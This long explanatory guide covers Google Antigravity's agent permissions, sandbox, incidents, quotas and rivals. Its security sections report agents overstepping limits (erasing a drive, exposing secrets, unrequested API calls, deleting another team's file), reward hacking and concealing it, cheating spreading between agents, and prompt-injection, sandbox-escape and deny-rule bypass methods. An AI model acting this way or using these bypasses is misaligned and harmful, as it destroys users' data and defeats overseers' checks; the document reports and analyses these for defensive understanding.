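An agent on a developer's computer can do almost anything the developer could do in a terminal, including deleting files and sending data to strangers, unless a setting prevents it. Antigravity limits its agents with permission rules, approval requests and a sandbox around the terminal. Users have still reported an erased drive and exposed passwords, and security researchers have found ways around the limits. The limits also do little to prevent cheating, where an agent stays within its permissions but only appears to have done the task.

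### Permission rules

A permission rule names an action and its target. For example, `write_file(src/)` covers writing files in the folder `src`, and `command(git)` covers running Git. The developer decides whether the harness allows the action, asks first or denies it. If several rules apply, deny takes priority over ask, and ask over allow, according to enola.dev's wiki page on Antigravity, which an AI model wrote in August 2026.

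Suppose the web shop's developer allows all Git commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The agent can then record its changes freely, but has to wait for approval before uploading them.

The order of priority among permission rules can have surprising effects. In *[Feedback/Bug] Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file)*, a forum user wanted an agent to read certain files freely but ask before changing them. Because a rule about writing a file also covers reading it, the ask rule overrode the user's allow rule, and the agent needed approval just to read the files.

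Rules can apply to one project, to every Antigravity product on the computer, or to all sessions of the command-line tool. Developers can't store them in the repository. If they could, a stranger could publish a repository that allowed every command, putting anyone who opened it at risk. But a repository can still include custom agents, whose files can let them run ordinary commands without asking, so developers should read those files before using a stranger's code.

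The harness has also sometimes failed to apply the rules correctly. In June 2026 Google fixed a bug in the command-line tool that dropped ask rules when the settings changed, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.10*. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, a user of a later version reported that the tool ignored an ask rule for `.env` files, which often contain passwords. The person who replied couldn't reproduce the problem.

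### Review settings and strict mode

A general setting determines what happens to terminal commands that no rule covers. Agentpedia lists three choices:

- **Request Review** asks the developer before running a command.
- **Proceed in Sandbox** runs commands inside the terminal sandbox without asking, and asks about anything outside it.
- **Always Proceed** runs every command that isn't on the deny list. Google labels this choice "high autonomy, high risk".

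Another setting determines whether the agent waits for approval of its plans and code changes. In the app, each project can have its own security settings, including which folders, websites and external tools its agents may use. In its tutorial for the editor, Google tells users to choose "Review-driven development" during installation.

Strict mode overrides looser settings and requires approval for terminal commands, scripts the agent runs in a browser, plans and code changes. It also ignores the developer's list of allowed terminal commands, which can cause confusion. The Hacker News (2026) adds that strict mode limits network access, blocks writing outside the workspace and runs all commands in a sandbox.

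Some ordinary tools can't work under these restrictions. svenknobloch, in *[Feature Request] Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode*, reported that the agent couldn't build or test Rust programs because Rust's tools keep some of their files outside the project. A developer facing this may turn strict mode off altogether, so svenknobloch's request for a list of exceptions was sensible.

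### The terminal sandbox

Permission rules apply to a command before it runs, but a command can start other programs. A developer might allow `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, without knowing that one of the tests deletes files. The terminal sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the command and everything it starts. Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* recommends the sandbox for trying out unfamiliar projects from the internet, whose scripts may be malicious.

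Each operating system needs its own kind of sandbox. The table uses the mechanisms listed by AgentUpdate Journal, a blog about AI agents.

| System | Mechanism | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | `sandbox-exec`, part of macOS | Researchers reported a way out in July 2026 |
| Linux | nsjail, an open-source Google tool | None found |
| Windows | AppContainer, part of Windows | Unavailable to some users in spring 2026; one user later reported damage to other programs |

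Google at first offered the sandbox only on macOS and left it disabled by default. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* still shows it disabled in the command-line tool's settings. The same screen shows approval requests enabled and access to files outside the project disabled, so the tool relies mainly on the developer's attention.

Some users had trouble after turning the sandbox on. The developer DeepakNess welcomed it, then called it "annoying as hell" because it kept asking for an administrator's command. On Windows, users in *[Bug] Error executing cascade step* got an error that the system didn't support sandboxing, and one complained that the problem had lasted a month. Google later added Windows support. But in July, a user reported in *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables* that the editor's sandbox left behind faulty permission entries, which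 stopped the chat program Discord and sometimes Antigravity itself from starting.

### Deleting a folder under different settings

Suppose the developer asks an agent to free disk space by deleting the web shop's build cache, a folder of temporary files. The right command is `rm -rf build/cache`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. But the agent might get the path wrong and try to run `rm -rf ~/photos`, which would delete the only copy of the shop's product photos, which are stored outside the project.

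| Setting | `rm -rf build/cache` | `rm -rf ~/photos` |
|---|---|---|
| Always Proceed, no sandbox | Runs at once | Runs at once, and the photos are gone |
| Always Proceed, with a deny rule for `rm` | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Request Review, no sandbox | Runs if the developer approves | Runs if the developer approves |
| Proceed in Sandbox | Runs at once | Needs approval to run outside the sandbox |
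| Strict mode | Runs in the sandbox if the developer approves | The sandbox blocks it even if the developer approves |

Request Review protects the photos only if the developer reads the path. Someone who has just approved twenty harmless commands may approve this one too. Strict mode is safer because a single careless click isn't enough to lose the photos.

The deny rule also stops the correct command, so the developer might narrow it to `rm -rf`. But an entry in the terminal's lists matches a command only if it begins with the same words. `rm -r -f` does the same thing, and the narrower rule would not block it. An agent could also delete the folder with a short Python program, which neither version of the rule would catch. A hook in Google's documentation for managed agents, which rejects commands containing `rm -rf`, has the same weakness.

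A sandbox protects files outside the project better than a list of forbidden commands does, but the agent can still delete any file inside the project. Git can restore files that the developer has committed, and the editor has a button that undoes an agent's changes back to a chosen point in the conversation. Neither replaces a backup of files that Git doesn't track.

### What subagents inherit

Subagents inherit the main agent's permissions, so a developer who chooses Always Proceed for the main agent may be applying it to a hundred subagents. If a subagent needs approval, the request goes to the main conversation. Since July 2026, the command-line tool has also forwarded requests from subagents started by other subagents, at any depth, according to NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.1*.

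This saves the developer from searching for stalled subagents. But a request from a deeply nested subagent may be hard to judge, because the developer hasn't read the work that led to it. If the invoice subagent asks to delete a folder called `old`, the developer may not know whether the invoice service still uses it.

Developers can write custom agents with fewer tools for jobs that need less access. The subagents that searched the three services for discounts, for example, didn't need to write files or run commands.

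### The erased drive

The best-known accident happened in late 2025, before Antigravity 2.0. A photographer and graphic designer asked an agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent ran a Windows command that deleted everything on the D: drive, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Dangerous Commands*. An option in the command suppressed the confirmation prompt. The user couldn't recover the files.

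The user had turned on Turbo mode, which ran commands without approval, much as Always Proceed does now. Request Review would have displayed the command first, and the user could have rejected it if they noticed that it targeted the whole drive. A sandbox would have been better, but Antigravity didn't have one for Windows at the time. Google doesn't appear to have published the cause or announced a specific fix.

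Agents from other companies have destroyed data too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents of all kinds. Of 3,607 complaints, a language model classed 622 as involving destructive actions and 121 as involving severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so these figures can't show how often such accidents happen.

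### Prompt injection and the flaws researchers found

The D: drive incident was an accident, but attackers can also deliberately cause an agent to do harm. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will probably read, such as a web page or a file in a repository. A language model receives the developer's request and the attacker's text in the same context window, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. If the web shop's agent summarises customer reviews, one review could contain an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger.

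The risk depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read reviews and write a summary could produce a misleading summary, but one that can also open the customer database and contact any website could leak the data.

*Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, describes a flaw that Mindgard reported to Google on 19 November 2025, the day after the first version of Antigravity came out. A malicious project could install a backdoor that ran an attacker's code every time the user opened Antigravity, even with no project open. Reinstalling the program didn't remove the backdoor. Antigravity asked users whether they trusted a project, but Mindgard argued that this gave little protection because users had to agree before they could use the product.

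Mindgard published its findings on 25 November. That day, Google replied that it had filed a report with the product team, according to Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*. It isn't clear when Google fixed the flaw.

Some flaws in Antigravity's first version had already been reported in Windsurf, whose technology Google licensed. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five flaws, including ways to steal data and to run commands through prompt injection. The researcher who wrote it had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025, before the licensing deal, and found that Antigravity still had them at launch. Google had six months before launch to find those reports, or four if it learned of them only through the deal.

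In April 2026, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security disclosed a flaw that got around strict mode. Antigravity's file search tool didn't check its input carefully enough, so an attacker could run code on the user's computer. An entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026), lists both prompt injection and an escape from the sandbox. Google patched the flaw after Pillar reported it. Even developers who had chosen the strictest setting were exposed, which is a reason to install updates promptly.

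### Incidents since Antigravity 2.0

Researchers have continued to find flaws since May. On 20 July, Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, reported a way out of Antigravity's sandbox on macOS. In the post's title, Lisichkin calls the sandbox "allow-default", meaning it permits whatever its rules don't forbid. That kind of sandbox breaks fewer programs, but its designers must anticipate every dangerous action. The post began a series on similar problems across AI coding agents. It is unclear whether Google has fixed this flaw.

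A user described a different kind of incident in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. On 2 August the user asked an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the command-line tool to repair garbled text in an online listing service, change three button labels and add tests. The live service was to stay paused until the user reviewed a test message. According to the user, the agent exposed secrets stored on the computer and contacted outside services without being asked.

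The approval mode was "Always Accept" and the network was on, so no setting would have stopped the agent. The instruction to keep the service paused was only in the prompt. This is one user's account, but it is believable because an agent trying to test a message has an obvious reason to look for a password and use it.

### How often agents cheat

Permissions determine which files and websites an agent can reach, but not whether it does the job honestly. Suppose the developer asks an agent to make the discount test pass. The agent can fix the price calculation or change the test to expect 50 euros instead of 45. Both require the same permission to edit files in the project.

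Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent satisfies the check that measures success without achieving its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 20 models do it. These are some of the results, with lower figures being better:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
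| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

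That example closely resembles the case of the web shop's cache. A sandbox wouldn't have helped if the agent needed access to the shared cache to do its job. The developer would have had to protect the other team's file with a separate rule, or check what the agent planned to delete.

The default model for managed agents was Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, according to Google's *Building Managed Agents*, and later became Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since November it has been Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated 70 percent less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test. Hydrogen still cheated in nearly one run in five, and the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents saved on Gemini 3.8 Flash still use it, so their developers should consider changing the model.

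These figures are evidence about the models that Antigravity uses and a good reason to check their work, but they aren't an error rate for Antigravity itself. Gray Swan ranks models, so the results don't measure the effect of Antigravity's instructions, hooks or reviewing agents. Scenarios designed to catch cheating also presumably offer more tempting shortcuts than most real tasks. An average can hide large differences between scenarios, since a model with a 20 percent cheating rate might cheat every time in five scenarios and never in the other twenty.

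Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that companies can't train models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check what it counted as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is more transparent. Efroni planted known shortcuts in programming tasks, so software can detect when an agent takes one, and has published the tasks and the agents' records.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. An Antigravity agent's walkthrough could also fail to mention cheating, so a developer should look at the changed tests too.

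### Cheating can spread through a team

Agents may also copy shortcuts they see in one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

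Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid didn't test Antigravity, but its ways of organising agents differ in how much of one another's work the agents see. Ordinary subagents have separate contexts and report only to the main agent, so the invoice subagent wouldn't normally see a cheat by the pricing subagent. The /swarm command gives agents a shared message board. The agent teams behind /teamwork-preview pass on logs of earlier attempts, and the agents in Google's operating-system build consulted old conversations they weren't supposed to have.

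Vaid's results suggest that a verifier should do more than mark a bad solution as rejected. If the pricing agent fakes a test, the safest response is probably to remove the fake from the shared record and tell the other agents only that the task is still open. However, another agent may then waste time on an honest mistake that the record would have helped it avoid.

### Will a person notice?

A developer who works with one agent can read its commands as they appear, but this becomes harder with every agent added. If each agent asks for approval 20 times an hour, the time available for each request falls from three minutes with one agent to 18 seconds with ten, even if the developer does nothing else.

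Many people will respond to permission requests by turning them off. In *Browser Use Issue allow always doesnt work* (Yasin_Hassanien), a user complained that Antigravity kept asking for a permission they had already granted. The reply recommended changing terminal commands from Request Review to Always Proceed. This might stop the interruptions, but it would also remove the check that could have saved the D: drive. Proceed in Sandbox would be a safer first choice where the sandbox works.

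More runs also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each run has a chance p of a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of an agent had a 1 percent chance of a harmful mistake, a figure invented for illustration, ten subagents would have about a 10 percent chance of making at least one. A task scheduled every hour would have an 82 percent chance of making at least one in a week. These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but those in a team may well not be, because the agents share a model and sometimes a flawed plan.

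Mistakes by scheduled agents can go unnoticed for hours. If an agent that updates prices every hour makes a mistake at one in the morning, it can repeat the mistake six times before anyone arrives at eight. Scheduled runs of a managed agent also share one sandbox, so a wrong price file from Monday night could become the basis for Tuesday's comparison.

Unattended work also depends more on the sandbox, and faults there are easy to miss. Google's change log, copied on Fedora Copr, a site for Linux software, records an early fix to the command-line tool's sandbox option, which didn't take effect properly in runs without a person present. In August Google fixed another bug, listed in NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.10*. The tool didn't record network requests blocked by the sandbox if the command otherwise finished normally. The data stayed on the computer, but the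 developer didn't learn that a program had tried to contact an outside server.

The simplest precaution is to give an unattended agent less access than one the developer is watching. Because Google lets each project have its own permissions, the web shop's developer could create a separate project for an hourly check of the live site. That agent would only need to read one website and report what it found, so the developer could block it from running terminal commands, visiting other sites or changing the shop's code.

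## What does it cost, and what did existing users lose?

Individuals can use Antigravity for free, or pay Google about $20 to $200 a month for a larger quota. Google doesn't publish how much work a quota covers, and it has changed the quotas several times. In May 2026, an update replaced existing users' editor with an app without one. Google then closed Gemini CLI to individuals in June and withdrew several models in the autumn.

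### Plans and quotas

In May, Google (2026) introduced a $100 version of its AI Ultra subscription and cut the price of the top version from $250 to $200. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained* (2026) lists the same US prices, last checked on 30 October. The last column divides each price by the size of the quota, measured in multiples of the AI Pro quota.

| Plan | Price per month | Quota | Price per Pro-sized quota |
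|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Smallest, refilled weekly | – |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 1 | $19.99 |
| AI Ultra 5x | $99.99 | 5 | $20.00 |
| AI Ultra 20x | $199.99 | 20 | $10.00 |

The $100 plan offers no discount on quota, though it includes extras such as 20 terabytes of storage. The $200 plan is much better value for anyone who can use the extra quota, because the second $100 buys fifteen more Pro-sized quotas at $6.67 each. Before May, the top plan cost $12.50 per Pro-sized quota.

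A paid plan has a quota that refills every five hours and a weekly limit on total use. If the web shop's developer reaches the weekly limit on Wednesday, the agents can't continue until that limit resets, even if the five-hour quota refills sooner (Agentpedia, *Antigravity Quota*, 2026). Google counts Gemini and Claude models separately, so the developer could switch to Claude in the meantime. The free plan has only a weekly quota.

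Google measures use by the "work done" by the agent (Google, 2025), so a difficult task uses more quota than a simple one. Users can see what percentage of their quota is left, but not how many tokens that represents.

### Credits and billing by token

Pro and Ultra subscribers can buy credits for use beyond their quota. Antigravity deducts these at Google's API price for the same model. The AI Credit Overages setting determines whether agents stop when the quota runs out ("Never") or continue on credits until the quota refills ("Always").

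"Never" is the safer choice for agents that run overnight. One developer reported using 635 credits in one session with Claude Opus, which would be about $6 at the March price of one cent per credit. Agentpedia couldn't confirm that price in October because Google shows prices only after sign-in.

Google bills managed agents separately, by token. *Agentic coding limits*, a third-party cost calculator, gives typical costs of $0.30 to $1.30 for writing a document and $0.70 to $3.25 for analysing data.

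Some users find the boundary between the two systems unclear. In *Google AI Ultra user seeing rate limits*, a subscriber on the $200 plan asked whether the command-line tool could ever use a separately billed API key, and requested a setting to prevent it. The post doesn't show that the tool does this.

### Why several agents use up a quota quickly

Suppose a five-hour quota is enough for one agent to work for four hours. If a main agent and four subagents each use it at that rate, it lasts 48 minutes. A developer who started them at nine in the morning would then have to wait until two in the afternoon.

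Five agents rarely complete five times as much work as one. At the token use that Li and colleagues measured for rival tools, a quota that covers ten tasks with one agent would cover three to seven with subagents. Moving some agents to the terminal probably wouldn't help, since users report that the app and the command-line tool share one weekly quota.

Nobody appears to have measured quota use systematically. The figures below are single reports from users, and Google hasn't confirmed them:

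- In March, a user reached the weekly limit after less than 9 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. Before January, the same user could get through 300 million input tokens and 1 to 2 million output tokens in a week. Input fell by 97 percent and output by 80 to 90 percent, so the user was probably also doing a different kind of work.
- Around the May launch, the user who wrote *Antigravity 2 eats more tokens than Opus 4.7 in Extended?* ran out after a few small tasks in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and had to wait four hours.
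- In July, the Ultra subscriber who wrote *Tokenomics for Ultra* had used 77 percent of the weekly Gemini limit after two sessions of two hours each. The five-hour quota still had plenty left. If each session fell within one five-hour period, the weekly limit was worth less than 2.6 full five-hour quotas.
- In a bug report on GitHub, the user mascarenhas wrote that custom agents in version 1.5.17 of the command-line tool used four times as much quota per token as in the version before.

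Agents can also waste quota. In the forum thread about an agent that kept repeating itself, the log shows 160 file reads and only two file writes.

### How the quotas have changed

Google introduced the five-hour refills for subscribers in December 2025. At the same time, it gave free users a larger weekly quota so they wouldn't run out as quickly in the middle of a project.

In March 2026, many Pro subscribers found their quota at zero and faced a wait of nearly a week, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). According to Google's plans page, Pro had a weekly limit and Ultra didn't. In *Pro subscription quota limit 7 days*, Google's staff recommended Ultra to developers who need "consistent, high-volume access" and suggested credits for Pro users with occasional heavy work. A user replied that the five-hour refills described in Google's documentation weren't happening. Agentpedia's timeline, which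 relies on forum posts and press reports, says Google restored the five-hour refills for Pro users on 13 March.

Ultra now has a weekly limit too, and it seems to have lost its included credits. In *Will Antigravity get Opus 4.8?*, a subscriber complained that Google had removed 25,000 of them. Agentpedia also lists 25,000 credits a month but couldn't verify the figure. At one cent each, they would have been worth $250, the full price of the old plan. A subscriber who used them all would have been better off on that plan, even though Google had promised "the exact same capabilities" for $50 less.

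On 1 December Google refilled everyone's Gemini quota. Three days later, TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported that Ultra quotas had dropped by about 40 percent and that the five-hour limits had disappeared from some users' screens. Antigravity users had complained in a Reddit thread and posted screenshots of their usage. If the report is right and the Pro quota hasn't changed, the $100 plan now costs about $33 for each Pro-sized quota it includes, and the $200 plan about $17. Without the five-hour limit, users could work longer at a stretch, but a large team of agents could also use up the whole week's quota in one session.

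Google refilled the quotas on 5 December to celebrate reaching 5 million weekly users. It was the nineteenth refill since May, according to *Google's Antigravity Hits 5 Million Weekly Users as Gemini Quota Resets* (Faisal, 2026). A refill about every ten days is generous, but developers can't plan around them because Google doesn't say when the next one will come.

### The update that replaced the editor

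In May, users of the original editor received Antigravity 2.0 as an automatic update. Google said in its launch post that the update would prompt them to choose whether to keep the editor as a separate program, and promised that "we won't disrupt your workflows right away". Gergely, who had already installed the new app separately, accepted the update in the old editor and ended up with two applications, neither of which was an editor.

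*Antigravity 2.0.2 changelog*, which is a forum post and not Google's own change log, lists other faults from the first days:

- The new installer took over the editor's program file, so opening the editor started the app instead.
- Old conversations and workspaces seemed to vanish, because the new editor stored its data in a different folder. Users could recover them by copying the old files across.
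- The app couldn't work properly with remote computers or with Linux running inside Windows.
- Users spent much of their quota trying to repair their setup.

Google responded within days. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the company refilled everyone's weekly Gemini quota on 22 May and released a patch with an "Open IDE" option on 23 May. Mohan acknowledged that Google "should have been clearer". Google had reasons for separating the app from the editor, but those reasons don't explain why it delivered such a large change as an automatic update.

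In *Google Antigravity 2.0 Review*, a forum user criticises the forced migration and the loss of direct code editing, but gives "highest praise" to the app's lower memory use, which they say fell from well over 1 gigabyte to between 150 and 500 megabytes. Much of the saving probably comes from leaving out the editor, so someone who runs the editor alongside the app would save less. The reviewer also thought the refilled quota was good compensation.

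### The end of Gemini CLI

Google announced on 19 May that individuals had until 18 June to move from Gemini CLI to the Antigravity CLI. The shutdown also covered the Gemini Code Assist extensions for code editors and GitHub, according to Voxlogue (2026). Companies that paid for Gemini Code Assist kept their access.

| In Gemini CLI | What happened in the Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|
| Skills, hooks and subagents | A migration command transfers them, according to Digital Applied |
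| Connections to MCP tool servers | Gergely found no way to transfer them in May; the app's first-run setup now offers to import them |
| Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which lets code editors control an agent | Missing at launch; later versions have an `agy acp` command |
| Open source code | Google keeps the new tool's code closed |

Gergely wrote in May that skills had no migration path either. He may have missed the command or written before Google released it. Copes describes the newer import, which also accepts settings from rival tools.

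The loss of the open code is permanent. A company that had adapted Gemini CLI to its own systems could no longer read or change the program its developers used. The move left Google with one harness to develop, but Gergely objected that Google had removed Gemini 3.5 Flash, then its newest model, from the old tool, which he saw as a way to force people to switch.

### A changing choice of models

The models available in Antigravity have changed often, especially those from other companies. The table shows what each plan offered on 30 October and the dates when Google removed, or planned to remove, a model.

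| Model | Free and AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 1 December) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon (until 1 December) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | No | Yes, except in free trials | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (until 2 November) | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS-120b (until 2 November) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The November removals left free users without any Claude models, and Antigravity without any from OpenAI.

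For months, subscribers' main complaint was that Google offered Claude Opus 4.6 but not the newer 4.7 and 4.8. Gergely found this odd because Google is an investor in Anthropic. In July, *Antigravity platform needs Claude model clarity* still asked for a timetable. In these threads, Google gave no reason for the delay. When the Claude models disappeared from some accounts, a reply in the thread called it "an intermittent issue" and advised users to restart Antigravity. One user, however, considered Opus 4.6 the best version.

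According to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026), Mohan said Google made the December removals to simplify the menu and give more computing power to Gemini 4 Neon, which more people use. EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026) notes that developers who had built their routines around the removed models have to choose another. The change has an upside, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs in Gray Swan's test, but users also lost what TechRadar calls "efficient workhorse models".

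### OpenClaw and other outside tools

In February 2026 Google blocked Antigravity users who had connected their subscriptions to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw had let them sign in with their Google account and then sent its own requests to Antigravity's models. The code that OpenClaw deleted in *refactor!: remove google-antigravity provider support* shows that the default model for this connection was Claude Opus 4.6, so users could run an Anthropic model in OpenClaw through their Google subscription.

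Google says its limits depend mainly on available capacity and exist to prevent abuse. An agent that runs day and night can use far more capacity on a flat-rate subscription than a person at a keyboard. But users had paid for their quota, and the rules on outside tools remained confusing for months.

In late November, a developer wrote that Google had banned his whole account while he was trying to use Antigravity. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google called the ban "a mistake on our part". It blamed a system meant to detect hijacked accounts and said the ban had nothing to do with AI use.

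Google rewrote the terms on 1 December. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that users who break Antigravity's rules can now lose access only to Antigravity, not to their email or photos. Users can also appeal.

The new terms let other programs call Antigravity's unmodified harness, for instance as a subagent. They still forbid using its sign-in credentials directly in other software, and sharing or reselling a personal quota. OpenClaw's old method therefore remains forbidden, but a similar agent could send the web shop's failing test to the Antigravity CLI and wait for the result.

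## How does it compare with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor?

Antigravity works much like Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, its three main rivals. In all four, a main agent can start subagents that have their own context windows and report back. The tools differ more in whether agents can message one another, how agents' edits are kept apart, and which models users can choose. In a November test that included three of the four, Antigravity solved fewer tasks than Claude Code did with any model, and took longer. However, Google has since withdrawn both models that Antigravity used there.

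When Google released Antigravity 2.0 in May, its rivals already had similar features. Willison (2026) found in March that many coding agents supported subagents, and the blogger baeseokjae reports that Cursor added worktrees to its Agents Window in April.

### The tools in late 2026

Claude Code runs in a terminal, in VS Code, in a desktop app or in the cloud. Codex runs in the ChatGPT desktop app, in a terminal and as an extension for code editors. Cursor is an editor that also has a command-line tool and cloud agents that each run in their own virtual machine. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the programme note for a talk by two Cursor engineers, reports that these cloud agents produced more than 30 percent of the code changes Cursor merged internally in May.

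The table relies mainly on the companies' documentation, including Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Cursor's *Subagents* and a guide to Codex by OpenAI.

| | Antigravity | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts subagents | The main agent, or the user on request | The main agent, or the user on request | The main agent, if the user or the project's instructions ask for it | The main agent, or the user on request |
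| Nesting | Subagents can start others | Three layers by default | Subagents can start others | Two layers |
| Messages between agents | On the /swarm message board | Between named subagents, and within agent teams | Yes, in newer versions | No, subagents report only to their parent |
| Keeping edits apart | Worktrees, which the main agent can create | Optional worktrees for subagents, none for agent teams | Users have to plan around conflicts | Worktrees or cloud machines, on request |
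| Where agents run | User's computer or Google's servers | User's computer or the cloud | User's computer; OpenAI's servers for ChatGPT Work | User's computer or the cloud |
| Models | Gemini, and some Claude models for subscribers | Claude | OpenAI's | Grok and Composer; Claude, GPT and Gemini cost extra |
| Open source | No | No | Yes | No |
| Price | $0 to $199.99 a month | Claude subscription, or by token | ChatGPT plan, or by token | $0 to $200 a month |

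Codex gives the user the most control over delegation. It starts subagents only if the user asks, or if a skill or the project's instruction file calls for them. This avoids surprise costs, but someone who doesn't know about subagents may never use them. ChatGPT Work, a related product that runs on OpenAI's servers, can delegate without being asked when it is set to Ultra, its highest reasoning level.

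The tools also limit the number of agents differently. By default, Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once. In June, OpenAI's sample settings for Codex allowed six agents at once and one layer of subagents. Google's Mohan has described Antigravity teams of more than 100 agents.

Cursor offers the widest choice of models, but its subscriptions cover only its own models. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month. Users need at least the $30 plan to run Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and they pay the model's API price from the first request. A developer whose main agent runs on Grok can still be charged for Claude if that agent chooses it for a subagent.

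Like Google, Cursor gives its heaviest users the best price. Its $200 plan includes 50 times as much use as its $8 plan, so the same amount of use costs half as much. But monthly prices are a poor guide to which tool is cheapest, because each company measures its quota differently. The cost of finishing the same tasks, which one of the tests below measured, is a better guide.

None of these tools suits a developer who wants to run their own model as easily as one of Google's. Antigravity can't connect to a developer's own model at all, which CBINEWS's *上手Antigravity 2* (2026) calls its greatest limitation.

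Grok Build, a newer rival from Elon Musk's xAI, does allow this. It came out in May as a closed-source terminal program that could run up to eight agents at once. xAI published the source code on 15 July, so developers can now compile it and use their own model with it for free, according to Amplifying's *Grok Build*. Cursor's $8 plan also includes it, because Cursor is now part of a joint subscription with Grok and the social network X.

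### Reporting to one agent or talking to the whole team

All four tools have subagents, which usually report only to the agent that started them. The clearest difference in design is Claude Code's agent teams, whose members share a task list and can message one another.

In the web shop, for example, the pricing and checkout subagents defined the loyalty discount differently, and neither could ask the other.

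Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the parts of a team. With one, the same job could go like this:

1. The lead, which is the session the developer talks to, writes the task list. The first task is to add the discount to the file that lists the fields of an order. The tasks for the three services depend on it.
2. The lead starts three teammates. Each is a separate Claude Code session with its own context window.
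3. The pricing teammate claims the first task. The others can't claim theirs until it is complete.
4. The pricing teammate defines the discount as a percentage and sends this definition to the other two.
5. The checkout teammate replies that its page needs an amount in euros. The pricing teammate changes the definition and marks the task as complete, and work on the services begins.

The task list prevents much of the trouble by itself, because no teammate writes code for a service until the field exists. An Antigravity agent could get the same benefit by writing the definition into a file before starting its subagents. Messages are more useful for questions nobody foresaw. If the invoice teammate discovers halfway through that its service rounds discounts to whole euros, it can message the pricing teammate without going through the lead.

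But teammates in an agent team all work in the same folder, so two that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes, a problem that worktrees solve. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends giving each teammate its own set of files. In the shop, only the pricing teammate should edit the shared file, and the others should send it their requests.

Enabling agent teams can remove worktree isolation that a developer thinks is in place. Claude Code sometimes names a subagent in order to message it later. With teams enabled, a named subagent starts as a teammate and runs in the main folder, even if its saved definition specifies a worktree. Developers who rely on worktrees should check how their agents start before enabling teams.

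Messages could also spread bad instructions, so Claude Code limits their authority. It tells the receiving agent that a message came from another agent, not the user. A teammate can't approve another teammate's permission request, or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to do what it was refused. These rules wouldn't stop a teammate from passing on a wrong definition or a dishonest shortcut, since neither needs permission.

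Anthropic still calls agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which would leave the checkout and invoice teammates waiting for a field that already existed. The lead can also stop work before the project is finished. Resuming an interrupted session doesn't bring back teammates that ran inside it.

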